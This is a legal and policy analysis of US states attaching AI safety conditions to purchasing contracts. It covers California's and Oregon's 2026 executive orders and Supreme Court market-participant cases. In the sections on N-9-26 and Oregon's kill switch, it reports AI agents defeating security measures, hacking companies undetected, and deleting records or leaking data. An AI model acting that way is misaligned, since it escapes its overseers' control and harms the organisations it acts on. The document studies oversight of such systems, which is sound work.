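# Can US states use their purchasing power to impose safety conditions on frontier AI developers?

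## How a state can set safety conditions as a buyer

A US state concerned about the risks of advanced AI can refuse to buy software from a company unless the company tests its models, publishes its safety plans or accepts an outside audit. Unlike a law, which binds every company within the state's reach, these conditions bind only companies that want the state's business. California and Oregon issued orders in 2026 that begin to write such conditions into state purchasing.

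Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A safety condition is a contract term or bidding rule that requires safeguards, evaluations, audits or disclosures related to an AI model's risks. Whether a state may lawfully impose one depends a good deal on how far the condition reaches beyond the product the state is buying.

### Why states look to purchasing

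Three states already regulate frontier developers directly. California was first, with *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), or SB 53, which covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. All frontier developers must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from developers above the revenue threshold.

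New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm Davis Polk describes it as close to SB 53, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), large developers must also register with the state's Department of Financial Services, which opened its portal in November 2026, a week before the Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit. Illinois followed in July 2026 and went further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

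The Trump administration has resisted state regulation of AI developers, notably in an executive order of December 2025. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that in June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. State politicians have also weakened their own AI legislation. California's governor vetoed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that California legislators added compulsory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before passage, and that New York's negotiators dropped it from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. Under both statutes, outside evaluation is optional, and developers need only disclose how far they used it.

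Purchasing looks easier by comparison, because a buyer can ordinarily choose its supplier and set its terms without a new AI statute. *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) makes this case and gives some evidence that states have hardly tried this approach. It analyzed thousands of state AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah and classed 77% of the provisions as standard boilerplate. Another 5.3% dealt with transparency, 3.0% with cybersecurity and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. The contracts covered all sorts of AI, much of it far from the frontier, and the number of clauses is a poor measure of how strictly any one of them binds. Still, the figures suggest that states have mostly bought AI on the same terms as other software.

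### From solicitation to contract

A large purchase normally begins with a solicitation, a public document that describes what the state wants, the terms it requires and how it will compare offers. Companies respond with bids or proposals. The state scores these against the published criteria and awards a contract made up mostly of standard terms that it uses for every purchase of that type. A losing bidder can usually protest if officials did not follow the rules. Debarment, which is separate from any single purchase, is a formal decision that a company may not receive state contracts for a set period, typically because of fraud, a criminal conviction or serious failure on an earlier contract.

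California's purchasing rules show where a state can add a safety condition. A bidder must tell the state if its offer includes generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content. Under the California Department of General Services' *2025 Summary of GenAI Changes*, the state can disqualify a bidder that fails to disclose this, and if the bidder does disclose it, the state can add special AI terms to the contract or reject a bid that presents "an unacceptable level of risk." The department's model terms, the *Generative AI Special Provisions*, require the contractor to give the state reasonable access to the system's security logs, among other things. The department's *GenAI Procurement Policy & Procedures* (2025) applies these rules, with some exceptions, to contracts of any form or dollar amount.

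California's guidance on *GenAI disclosure and contract language* forbids agencies from changing the standard terms without prior approval. Under the California Legislature's *Public Contract Code section 12101.2*, the Department of General Services negotiates commonly used technology terms with interested vendors in advance. If the state wants further changes for a particular purchase, it must identify them to every bidder before bids are due. A safety condition should therefore appear in the solicitation. If officials added it after choosing a winner, both the winner and the losing bidders would have grounds to complain.

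### Shared contracts and resellers

States often negotiate once on behalf of many buyers. In late 2025, the California Department of Technology (2025) invited proposals for generative AI office tools that state agencies could buy through a shared arrangement. In June 2026, the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2026) announced an agreement that lets state agencies use Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, at half the usual price per seat. Cities and counties can get the same discount, according to Fox Business' *Newsom's office touts Anthropic 'partnership,' 50% discount on Claude AI*. A safety condition in a statewide agreement would cover every department that buys under it. If the agreement lacks one, each department has to ask for it separately, with less business to offer in return.

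States can also set conditions when they buy through multistate contracts, in which one state runs the competition and negotiates a master agreement that others can join without repeating the work. They usually do this through NASPO ValuePoint, the cooperative purchasing program of the National Association of State Procurement Officials. The program's current software contract, led by Utah, has 58 suppliers and runs from September 2026 to September 2036, according to NASPO ValuePoint's *Cloud and Software Solutions*. A state joins by signing a participating addendum. NASPO ValuePoint's *Cloud & Software Solutions* page describes this shorter document as listing which agencies, cities, universities or school districts may buy. The addendum is the natural place for a state to add its own requirements, because Utah negotiated the master agreement. Ten years is a long time in AI, and a state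 that signs without a safety term may find it hard to get one later.

Many of the suppliers on these contracts are resellers, companies that sell other firms' software to the government under their own contracts. Carahsoft, one of the largest, holds a master agreement with NASPO ValuePoint, and its reseller list for its Arkansas contract shows a further tier of local firms beneath it (Carahsoft, 2026). The California Department of Technology's *Tech Alert* allows state departments to buy an AI tool from a vendor or a reseller when no existing state contract offers it, but they must still complete a risk assessment.

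Resellers complicate safety conditions because the frontier developer may have no contract with the state. The state can still require a model to pass a test and refuse to pay the reseller if it fails. But a reseller cannot make the developer maintain certain practices across its whole business. For that, the state would need a written commitment from the developer itself, or a rule that the reseller may offer only models whose developers have made one.

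### Three kinds of condition

A *delivered-product condition* covers only the model or service that the state is buying. For example, a state might require an independent tester to confirm that a chatbot refuses to help with cyberattacks before any state employee can use it. California's clause on security logs is a mild condition of this kind.

A *company-wide condition* covers the vendor's conduct toward everyone. The state might buy only from developers that keep a safety framework for all their frontier models, including models the state will never use and models the developer runs only internally.

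An *exclusion rule* bars a company from state contracts because of something it did elsewhere. For example, a state could refuse for three years to buy from any developer that a court has penalized for failing to report a safety incident. The developer would be excluded even if it offered the best and safest product. An exclusion rule resembles ordinary debarment but can be based on almost any conduct, while debarment is usually based on conduct that bears on whether the company will perform its contract honestly and competently.

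These conditions overlap more in their practical effects than in their definitions. A frontier developer generally sells much the same model to all its customers, so a safeguard added to satisfy California may also protect users in Ohio. The developer could instead build the safeguard into a separate version for the state and leave its other versions unchanged. The legal question depends mainly on what the condition demands, and a delivered-product condition lets the developer choose between these two approaches.

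A state can borrow from SB 53 for both delivered-product and company-wide conditions. The transparency report covers a single model, so a buyer could ask for the report on the model it is buying as a delivered-product condition. The safety framework and the duty to report incidents cover the developer's whole frontier business, so a contract that repeats them imposes a company-wide condition. A contract that requires independent evaluation goes beyond SB 53.

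Buyers also need a way to check compliance, but few agencies have staff who can test a frontier model. They may be able to rely on independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that a state recognizes as competent to assess AI models for safety risks. In September 2026, California created an AI auditing framework that includes these organizations, following Connecticut and Virginia, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). A purchasing office could accept such an organization's report as proof of compliance instead of running its own tests.

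### Four legal questions

Any of these conditions has to survive four separate legal challenges, and a state can win on three and still lose the case.

The US Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against interstate trade or burden it unduly, even where Congress has passed no law on the subject. This limit is called the dormant Commerce Clause, and a state statute that governs how a company in another state develops its products is open to challenge under it. New York's legislators narrowed the RAISE Act to models developed or operated in New York. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says this change may help against legal challenges.

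Under the market participant exception, the dormant Commerce Clause does not restrict a state that acts as an ordinary buyer or seller rather than as a regulator. Such a state may choose its trading partners much as a private company does, but it is hard to decide when a state has stopped acting as an ordinary buyer. A private company might well require a misuse test for software it is about to install. It would less often make its order depend on how the supplier treats other customers, and the more such a condition departs from normal commercial behavior, the more it looks like regulation through a contract.

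Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. Congress can preempt state law expressly. Courts also find preemption where a company cannot obey both laws, where the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one, or where federal law leaves states no room to regulate in a field. A related form of the market participant exception partly protects states from preemption. When a federal statute displaces state regulation, courts often assume that Congress did not mean to stop states from managing their own purchases. That assumption gives way if the statute's wording covers purchasing too, or if the state is using its contracts to set policy for an industry. Under the June 2026 House draft, the result may depend on whether a condition would "target the development" of a model. A test of a finished chatbot does not obviously do that, while a required framework for training every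 future model might.

The First Amendment protects companies as well as individuals against government control of their speech, even when the government is a customer. A safety condition that requires a public report makes the developer speak, and an exclusion rule could punish a developer for a position it took in public. The market participant exception is no defense to a First Amendment claim, because it concerns the division of power over commerce rather than individual rights.

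A state's own procurement law may block a condition before any federal question arises. Legislatures decide who may set contract terms, what officials may consider in choosing a contractor and which grounds justify debarment. A governor can direct executive agencies but cannot set those statutes aside, and the state's status as a market participant does not give an agency more power under them. In California, a developer could question whether an agency may require by contract the outside evaluation that legislators removed from SB 53. Cities are more constrained because SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since January 2025 that specifically concern "the regulation of frontier developers" and their management of catastrophic risk. A city that put a company-wide condition into its software contracts would have to persuade a court that it was acting as a buyer rather than a regulator.

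## The 2026 purchasing orders in California and Oregon

The governors of California and Oregon signed three executive orders in 2026 that bear on safety conditions for frontier AI developers. California's N-5-26, of March 30, covers purchasing but barely addresses the dangers specific to frontier models. California's N-9-26, of September 18, addresses those dangers, but through regulation. Oregon's EO 26-26, of September 23, uses state purchasing to address frontier models directly. None of these orders by itself puts a safety condition into a contract, because officials must first decide what the conditions should be.

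### California's vendor certifications

California's *Executive Order N-5-26* gave the Department of General Services and the Department of Technology 120 days to recommend new vendor certifications to Governor Gavin Newsom. Companies seeking contracts would submit these signed statements to "attest to and explain" their policies and safeguards for protecting public safety and preventing misuse of their technologies.

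Newsom listed the subjects that the certifications should cover:

- illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images
- harmful bias, including the use of models without governance to reduce the risk of it
- violations of civil rights and liberties, including free speech, voting, human autonomy and protection from unlawful discrimination, detention and surveillance.

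The order gives the departments little power of their own. The certifications "may be incorporated" into state contracting, so the governor could receive the recommendations and adopt none of them. The certifications can also be used only "where consistent with existing procurement statutes and regulations." If those statutes do not let an agency reject a bidder for having a weak safety policy, the legislature would have to change them.

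Lawyers described the order differently. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) called it "legally modest in its ambition," while Cleary Gottlieb's *California Issues Executive Order on Procurement* (2026) described it as "establishing new requirements" for companies that want state business. The order's text supports Ropes & Gray's description, since vendors had nothing new to sign on March 30. *California's AI Contradiction*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that the order "applies stringent standards" without the analysis Newsom had demanded when he vetoed SB 1047. It is hard to see which standards the institute meant, because the order names subjects and leaves the standards to the departments. The complaint about analysis is fairer, because Newsom cited no evidence on which AI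 risks state purchases create or worsen.

Even if California adopts the certifications, they may not require much of developers. A developer with poor safeguards could comply with a duty to "attest to and explain" by describing them accurately. The certifications' effect would depend on how officials use the answers. California's purchasing rules already let the state disqualify a bidder that hides its use of generative AI. But when officials introduced a new disclosure form, they told vendors that they would not use it to disqualify anyone, according to Industry Insider — California. If they treat the new certifications the same way, the state will learn more about its vendors without rejecting any of them. Officials could make the certifications more effective by scoring the answers, or by writing them into the contract so that dropping a safeguard would be a breach.

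The list mentions neither catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, nor loss of control, where an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. The departments could still have included both, because the list is "not limited to" its examples and the order refers to public safety in general. Catastrophic misuse fits easily under "preventing the misuse of their technologies," but loss of control fits less well because it can happen without anyone misusing the system. A certification that closely follows the order's wording could therefore miss loss of control.

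The directive applies to "entities seeking to do business with the state." For frontier AI, that phrase is broader than it needs to be, since it could cover a building contractor that uses AI to screen job applicants. It is also too narrow, because when a department buys a model through a reseller, the reseller would certify its own policies and the department would need a separate statement from the developer.

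### Federal designations and barred contractors

N-5-26 also affects which companies can sell to California. Newsom told the state's chief information security officer to review any new federal supply chain risk designations, which restrict government purchases from a named company on security grounds. If the officer finds a designation "improper," the two departments must issue guidance so that agencies can "continue to easily procure" from the company. The order sets no test for what is improper and no deadline for the review. It also leaves unclear whether a designation made before March 30 counts as new.

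The guidance would tell California agencies how to spend California's money, but it could not lift a restriction that binds the state for another reason, such as a term in a federal grant. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* therefore slightly overstates the guidance's reach when it describes a power to "bypass" federal designations. Even within that limit, a state that sets aside a federal security finding risks a preemption claim like the one that defeated Massachusetts's purchasing law on Burma.

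The order's exclusion rule is still only a plan. The Government Operations Agency, which oversees both departments, also had 120 days to recommend changes to the rules on suspending contractors or declaring them ineligible. The changes are meant to keep state bodies from contracting with companies "judicially determined to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties." That wording requires a court ruling against the company. An investigation would not be enough, and presumably neither would a settlement in which the company admits nothing. The agency would still have to decide whether a ruling under appeal counts, how serious the violation must be and how long the exclusion lasts.

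Few violations of AI safety law would trigger this rule. Suppose a court penalizes a developer under SB 53 for failing to report a critical safety incident. That duty concerns catastrophic risk, so the developer could remain eligible for state contracts unless the incident also involved privacy or civil liberties. California could write a similar rule for safety violations, but Newsom did not ask the agency to consider one.

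The rest of N-5-26 mostly concerns the state's own use of AI. Agencies must give employees access to "vetted" generative AI tools with privacy and cybersecurity safeguards, expand training, and build a pilot app or website that helps residents find government services. They must also publish a toolkit for collecting less personal data, including special contract provisions for departments to use. The Department of Technology must issue guidance on watermarking images and video that state bodies generate or substantially alter with AI. Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* explains that this guidance draws on code sections that already impose transparency duties on large generative AI providers.

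### What followed the July deadline

The 120 days ended on July 28, 2026. By early December, neither the proposed certifications nor the ineligibility rules appeared to be public. They may still exist, because the order required agencies to submit them to the governor but not to publish them. Newsom cited N-5-26 in his September order but mentioned no results from it.

The little evidence of activity after the deadline is weak. NationGraph's *California's AI procurement clock ran out and the RFPs started pouring in* cites minutes dated August 26 from an irrigation district in Grass Valley, which record that the district was drafting an AI governance policy. NationGraph takes this as a sign of "downstream pressure" from the order. But the minutes list cybersecurity, data privacy and ethical risks, any of which would give a water utility reason to write a policy even without the order. They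 contain no information about vendor certifications.

California kept buying AI in the meantime. Newsom's office announced its half-price agreement for Anthropic's Claude in June, a month before the certifications were due. If the state adopts certifications later, it can apply them to that agreement only through an amendment, a renewal or an existing term that allows new requirements.

Bloomberg Government's commentary predicted that a purchasing order would be "faster than legislation and harder to unwind than policy." The first eight months do not support the claim about speed, and the claim about durability is doubtful because Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, can revoke the order when he takes office in January 2027. A developer probably cannot challenge the order in the meantime, because it imposes no terms on anyone. A developer would have stronger grounds to sue once a department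 put a certification into a solicitation.

### Oregon's order on frontier models

Oregon's order, "Establishing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Procurement Standards for State Government," deals with the risks that California's certification list leaves out. KEPW – Whole Community News' *Oregon executive order advances AI safety, oversight* (2026) includes a statement from Governor Tina Kotek's office outlining the main provisions. The state's chief information officer must develop "standards or criteria for adequate third-party review for AI safety." The state must also assess whether it could require a "kill switch," a means of shutting down a frontier model quickly.

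Oregon's chief information officer must give the governor a proposal for carrying out the order within 90 days, by December 22, 2026. The order took effect immediately and lasts until the governor ends it, and she must reassess the need for it every three months. Porter (2026) reported in *Gov. Tina Kotek orders new AI safety standards for Oregon state agencies* that the order covers the executive branch and the frontier models that state government uses.

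No draft criteria appeared to be public by early December, and the word "adequate" leaves the hardest choices open. Oregon must decide whether a model has to pass an outside review or only undergo one, and whether a reviewer that the developer chose and paid is independent enough. Developers also replace their models often, so a review completed when the contract is signed may soon describe a system that state employees no longer use. The criteria would need to require a new review after a substantial change, or at least a notice that lets the state ask for one.

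A kill switch in a contract could mean two different things. Oregon might want to cut off an AI agent's access to state systems immediately if the agent starts deleting records or sending data to outsiders. The state can do much of this itself by revoking the agent's accounts and passwords, though it may need the vendor's help to stop tasks running on the vendor's servers. Oregon might instead require the developer to be able to shut the model down for every customer. That could matter a great deal in an emergency, but it goes well beyond what a state needs to protect its own offices. The study will be more useful if it separates the two, because Oregon, as a buyer, has a much stronger claim to the first.

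Kotek's order builds on rules for Oregon's own employees. Under a responsible AI policy that took effect on June 16, human oversight "must be intentionally built into AI adoption" (State of Oregon, 2026). The policy doesn't cover everyday features such as predictive text in word processors, route changes in map apps and web search results. It affects vendors indirectly, because an agency that has to keep a person in charge will need a tool that lets someone check the output before acting on it. But an agency could comply fully and still buy a model that no outsider has tested for dangerous capabilities. EO 26-26 addresses that gap.

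Oregon also has a statute, signed by Governor Kotek in June 2025, that excludes some AI from state systems. BillSponsor's *Oregon House Bill 3936* (2025) summarizes it as a ban on hardware, software and services that use AI from certain developers or owners. A vendor therefore cannot avoid the ban by building a barred model into its own software. Oregon could similarly write its review criteria to cover the underlying model, whichever company holds the contract. That would solve the reseller problem that California's wording creates.

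Other governors have acted on AI without setting terms for AI vendors. In September, Virginia's governor, Abigail Spanberger, issued an order that tightens standards for data centers, which house the computers that run AI (Teale, 2026, *Governors take major actions on AI*). Such an order may affect developers' costs, but it does not make model safety a condition of selling to the state.

### Auditors from California's new laws

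Oregon and other buyers could find reviewers through the auditing framework that California created in September 2026. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Newsom signed two laws to set it up. SB 813 covers independent verification organizations. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, who assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

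A purchasing office could use a verification organization to test whether a model gives useful help to someone planning a cyberattack, and an auditor to check whether a developer has complied with SB 53. In N-9-26, Newsom described verification organizations as bodies that review models and "make recommendations to address identified risks." A contract that relies on such a review should therefore specify what happens after it. Otherwise a developer could obtain a critical report, ignore its recommendations and still claim to have met the condition.

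California's *Executive Order N-9-26* requires the Government Operations Agency to publish the criteria and application procedures for verification organizations by May 1, 2027. The agency must complete the first stage of a second set of statutory duties, apparently the auditor registry, by December 1, 2027. Oregon's proposal is due more than four months before California's criteria, so Oregon cannot require a review by a California-recognized organization from the start. It could write its own interim standard and accept California's recognition later. Connecticut and Virginia created their frameworks earlier and might also supply reviewers.

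N-9-26 also shows what California wants to demand from frontier developers as a regulator. Its preamble refers to apparent attempts to use AI products to make biological weapons. It also describes AI agents that defeated their developers' security measures and hacked other companies, in some instances undetected for months. Newsom asked the Government Operations Agency to study four changes to state law:

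- requiring large frontier developers to host verification organizations in their labs for periodic audits
- requiring independent verification of their safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- requiring a kill switch for frontier models, with continuing checks that it works
- adding more loss-of-control events to the incidents that developers must report.

According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the agency's November report went further and recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. These powers would need legislation, because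 a buyer can refuse to renew a contract but cannot order a company to turn off a model that other people are using.

Newsom plans to issue another order in the week of December 7, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026). The order would let agencies begin administrative work on AI safety bills that lawmakers have drafted but not passed. Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on "robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and real shutdown authority." Neither the order as described nor Becerra's promise concerns purchasing.

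New regulation could still make purchasing conditions easier to write. If California requires independent testing, repeating the requirement in a contract will add little there, but Oregon could ask a developer for a copy of the report it had already prepared for California. Oregon would not have to find a reviewer, and the developer would have almost no extra work or expense, though it would risk disclosing confidential material.

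### The provisions by kind of condition

The table below sorts the provisions by what they would require if a state applied them to a frontier developer.

| Provision | Kind of condition | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| N-5-26: vendor certifications | Company-wide as worded; could be limited to the product | Recommendations due in July, apparently unpublished |
| N-5-26: ineligibility after a court ruling | Exclusion rule, for privacy and civil liberties | Recommendations due in July, apparently unpublished |
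| N-5-26: review of federal designations | None; helps a company remain a supplier | In effect |
| N-5-26: vetted tools and privacy clauses | Delivered-product | Instructions to agencies |
| N-5-26: watermarking | None; covers the state's own images and video | Guidance due in July |
| EO 26-26: third-party safety review | Delivered-product if it covers the model bought; company-wide if it covers the developer's practices | Proposal due December 22 |
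| EO 26-26: kill switch | Delivered-product for the state's own access; company-wide for all users | Under study |
| Oregon's June 2026 AI policy | None; governs state employees' use | In effect |
| Oregon HB 3936 | Closest to an exclusion rule, but based on who made or owns the AI | Law |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | None; create a supply of reviewers | Law, with deadlines in 2027 |
| N-9-26: four proposed legal changes | Mostly company-wide, but imposed by regulation | Studied; bills drafted |

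California's certifications are company-wide mainly because of how Newsom phrased the directive. A vendor would describe "their policies and safeguards" for "their technologies," with no mention of the product on offer. The departments could narrow this without losing much by asking what safeguards apply to the model in the bid, which uses they block, and how the vendor tested them. The answers would be easier to check, and the state would have a clearer reason to ask for them. The drawback is that California would learn nothing about models that a developer keeps for internal use, which may be its most dangerous ones.

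Oregon can make a similar choice when it drafts its criteria. A review limited to the purchased model could still cover catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and attempts to evade human control. It would reveal less about how the developer secures its unreleased models or responds to incidents elsewhere.

### Statements that could hurt the states in court

The preamble to N-5-26 calls public procurement "one of the most powerful tools available to governments to shape market behavior." An opponent could cite this as evidence that California was trying to regulate the AI industry rather than acting as an ordinary buyer. The Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion about Wisconsin, which had blacklisted repeat violators of labor law and defended the policy as a purchasing decision.

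Commentators have already helped opponents somewhat. DLA Piper (2026) opened its account of the order with the phrase. The Government Contractor (2026), a legal publication, predicted that California's terms would probably affect companies' AI policies nationally or even globally. A prediction about effects does not prove purpose, and any very large customer influences what its suppliers do. But the prediction and the preamble both support the opponents' argument, and a developer's lawyers would surely cite them together.

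Kotek's statement carries a similar risk. She promised to use her executive authority "until the Oregon Legislature and Congress can pass comprehensive standards for AI companies," which makes the purchasing order sound like a temporary substitute for regulation. The order's title and scope help Oregon's case, since both refer to what state government buys and uses. That case would be weaker if the final criteria covered models the state has no plans to use.

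California could reply that the federal government also uses contracts to influence AI companies. Morgan Lewis' *California Executive Order Expands AI Oversight Through State Procurement* (2026) points to a federal order that allows agencies to buy only those language models that follow its "Unbiased AI Principles." The comparison has some political force but is a weak legal defense, because the dormant Commerce Clause and preemption limit only the states.

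A preamble is unlikely to settle the matter, because it doesn't bind vendors and a court would also look closely at the term the state adopted. It would weaken a company-wide condition most, since that kind of condition is already harder to explain as a buyer's concern.

Agencies can improve their position by recording why they need a condition when they add it to a solicitation. N-9-26 contains a good reason, although Newsom used it to justify regulation. If AI agents have hacked companies and gone unnoticed for months, a state that plans to give such agents access to tax or medical records has an obvious interest in independent testing first.

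## State cement, city building sites and Alaskan timber

A developer that challenged a safety condition under the dormant Commerce Clause would first have to persuade a court that the state was regulating rather than buying. The Supreme Court developed this distinction in four cases between 1976 and 1984, involving junk cars, cement, building workers and logs. In each case, a state or city had favored its own residents or businesses, which is mainly what the Clause forbids. A safety condition normally treats in-state and out-of-state developers alike, so a state defending one starts from a stronger position than any of the governments in those cases.

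### Junk cars and cement

Starting in 1969, Maryland paid scrap processors, including those in other states, a bounty for every Maryland-titled junk car they scrapped. In 1974 the legislature began to require proof of ownership for old cars that no longer ran, and it demanded more paperwork from out-of-state processors than from local ones. A Virginia plant then received far fewer Maryland cars, and its owner sued.

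The Court upheld the program in *Hughes v. Alexandria Scrap* (1976), although it accepted that the new rule reduced trade between the states. Justice Harry Blackmun later summarized the reasoning in *Reeves, Inc. v. Stake* (1980). Maryland had not banned or regulated the movement of junk cars but had "entered into the market itself to bid up their price." A state that takes part in a market this way may favor its own citizens unless Congress forbids it. Justice William Brennan dissented and would have kept the Clause's usual limits. Maryland was an unusual buyer because it paid for cars it never received. A state that buys an AI assistant for its own staff better fits the description of a market participant.

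*Reeves* applied the exception to a state acting as a seller. South Dakota had built a cement plant after shortages around 1919, and by the 1970s about 40% of the output went to other states. Reeves, a Wyoming concrete company, had bought 95% of its cement there for twenty years. In 1978 the plant had production problems during a construction boom, and the state decided to supply South Dakotans first. Reeves could not find another supplier and cut production by 76%.

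The company lost five to four. Blackmun wrote for the majority that the Clause was a response to taxes and regulations that obstruct private trade, and that nothing in the Constitution's plan stops states from operating in the market themselves. Private traders can choose their customers, and he thought it fair for states that go into business to have the same freedoms, because they often carry the same legal burdens as private firms. He also quoted a 1940 decision that the government may "fix the terms and conditions upon which it will make needed purchases," but acknowledged that this principle might have limits.

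Justice Lewis Powell's dissent is almost as useful to a state buyer as the majority opinion, because even the four dissenters would have left ordinary government purchasing alone. Powell objected that South Dakota was withholding cement to benefit private companies, for political reasons that would hardly matter to a private producer, and that a law imposing the same policy on private plants would be unconstitutional. But he accepted that the Clause does not restrict a state procuring goods and services "for the operation of government." He cited a Florida law, upheld by a federal court in 1972, that required the state to buy its printing from in-state shops.

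### Boston's workforce rule

The next case is closer to a safety condition than these two, because it concerned what a government may demand of a contractor rather than whom it deals with. In 1979 the mayor of Boston ordered that city residents make up at least half the workforce on any construction project that used city money or money the city administered. In 1980 the order applied to about $54 million of the $483 million spent on construction in Boston. Massachusetts's highest court struck the order down, partly because it would hurt specialist firms with permanent crews from other states and partly because it was broader than the city needed.

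In *White v. Massachusetts Council of Construction Employers* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for seven justices, considered both objections irrelevant. A court weighs the burden on outsiders only after it decides that the city is regulating, and Boston was spending its own money on its own projects. Rehnquist acknowledged in a footnote "some limits" on conditions that reach beyond the parties a government deals with. He did not define them, because everyone the order affected was, "in a substantial if informal sense," working for the city.

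Blackmun, who had written *Reeves*, dissented on this point, and Justice Byron White joined him. Blackmun distinguished choosing a contractor from telling the contractor whom to hire, which he called "the essence of regulation." He also expected the rule to affect projects that had nothing to do with the city, because a firm with a permanent crew could not easily swap workers between jobs and would have to favor Bostonians on those projects too.

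Much of the money came from federal grants, and the Court upheld the order for those projects on a separate ground, that the federal programs' regulations allowed this kind of local preference. A state that pays for AI with a federal grant should therefore check the grant's terms rather than assume that the exception covers the purchase.

### Alaska's timber and the plurality's limit

The following year the Court tried to define the exception's limits, but only half the participating justices agreed on them. Alaska had offered to sell about 49 million board-feet of state-owned timber on condition that the buyer partly process the logs in Alaska before shipping them out, and it charged a much lower price in return. South-Central Timber, an Alaskan company, had no mill and sold whole logs, almost all of them to Japan. It sued to block the condition.

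In *South-Central Timber Development v. Wunnicke* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court first considered Alaska's argument that Congress had approved the requirement, since a similar one applied to timber from federal land in the state. Six justices rejected this argument. Congress can authorize a state to burden interstate trade, but it must make its intention "unmistakably clear," and a parallel federal policy is not enough. Courts would reject the same argument if California defended a safety condition by pointing to the federal government's terms for buying AI.

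White then wrote that the exception lets a state burden commerce in the market where it participates but not impose conditions with "a substantial regulatory effect outside of that particular market." Alaska sold timber and processed none, so in his view it was using its position in the timber market to control the processing market. He drew the line there mainly because a private seller usually has little interest in what a buyer does with goods after paying for them, and because Alaska was governing its buyers' dealings with other companies after the sale. Boston's rule, by contrast, had applied during work in which the city still had a stake. Since the exception did not apply, Alaska's requirement failed as plain protectionism.

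Only Brennan, Blackmun and Justice John Paul Stevens joined this part of the opinion. Brennan added that the dispute showed the "inherent weakness of the doctrine," which he had opposed since the Maryland case. Powell and Chief Justice Warren Burger would have sent the question back to the court of appeals, and Justice Thurgood Marshall did not take part.

Rehnquist dissented, joined by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, and called the plurality's line "artificial and unconvincing." As he read the earlier cases, Alaska could have sold only to companies with mills in the state, subsidized the mills, or paid for the processing and sold the processed timber. He saw no good reason to forbid the method Alaska had chosen. White had relied partly on antitrust law, which restricts some of the terms a seller can impose on its buyers. Rehnquist replied that antitrust law binds a state only when it acts as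 a market participant, which made it a strange basis for calling Alaska a regulator. His argument on this point was stronger than White's, but it doesn't show that a state should be free to attach any condition it likes.

A plurality's reasoning does not bind lower courts as a majority's does, though they may find it persuasive. But all nine justices in the Boston case had accepted that there must be some limit, so a state would be unwise to assume there is none. The harder problem is how to define the market. White wanted a narrow definition because a broad one could let the exception defeat the rule. *The Market Participant Doctrine and the Clear Statement Rule* objects that if courts define the market by looking at the burden on trade, cases may depend on economic findings that are very difficult to manage. In an AI case, the developer would probably describe the market as office software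 for state employees, and the state would describe it as frontier models in general.

### Conditions on the model the state buys

A condition on the delivered product should survive under any of these opinions. If Oregon requires an independent misuse test of a model before its employees use it, the state is specifying what it wants in the market where it is the buyer. Its interest also lasts as long as the contract, because employees will keep sending records to the model and acting on its answers. Oregon's position is therefore more like Boston's, which was still paying for the construction work, than Alaska's, which had already sold its timber.

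The developer might answer that a safeguard added for Oregon changes its product for the whole country. Blackmun made the same argument about permanent crews in 1983, and it failed even though the parties had agreed that a small number of contractors did have permanent out-of-state crews. If a state can affect outsiders without becoming a regulator, it should not become one because a developer decides to keep a single version of its product.

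Requiring an outside test raises a smaller difficulty. White objected that Alaska forced its buyers to deal with "a stranger to the contract," and a developer that has to hire an evaluator could object on the same ground. The comparison is weak because the evaluator examines what the state is buying, but a state could avoid the argument by hiring the evaluator itself.

The Boston case also helps states that buy AI through resellers. Boston's order applied to the employees of subcontractors, who had no contract with the city and were not paid by it. A developer whose model state employees use through a reseller is in a similar position, so by the same reasoning a state's condition could apply to the developer, but only for work done for the state.

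### Conditions on the whole company

In *Wunnicke*, White wrote that if every contract term were acceptable, Boston could have imposed its residency rule on all the projects of any employer that did business with the city. He plainly thought that went too far. A state that buys one chatbot and requires a safety framework for every frontier model the developer trains is doing something very similar, and it would probably lose the exception under the plurality's rule.

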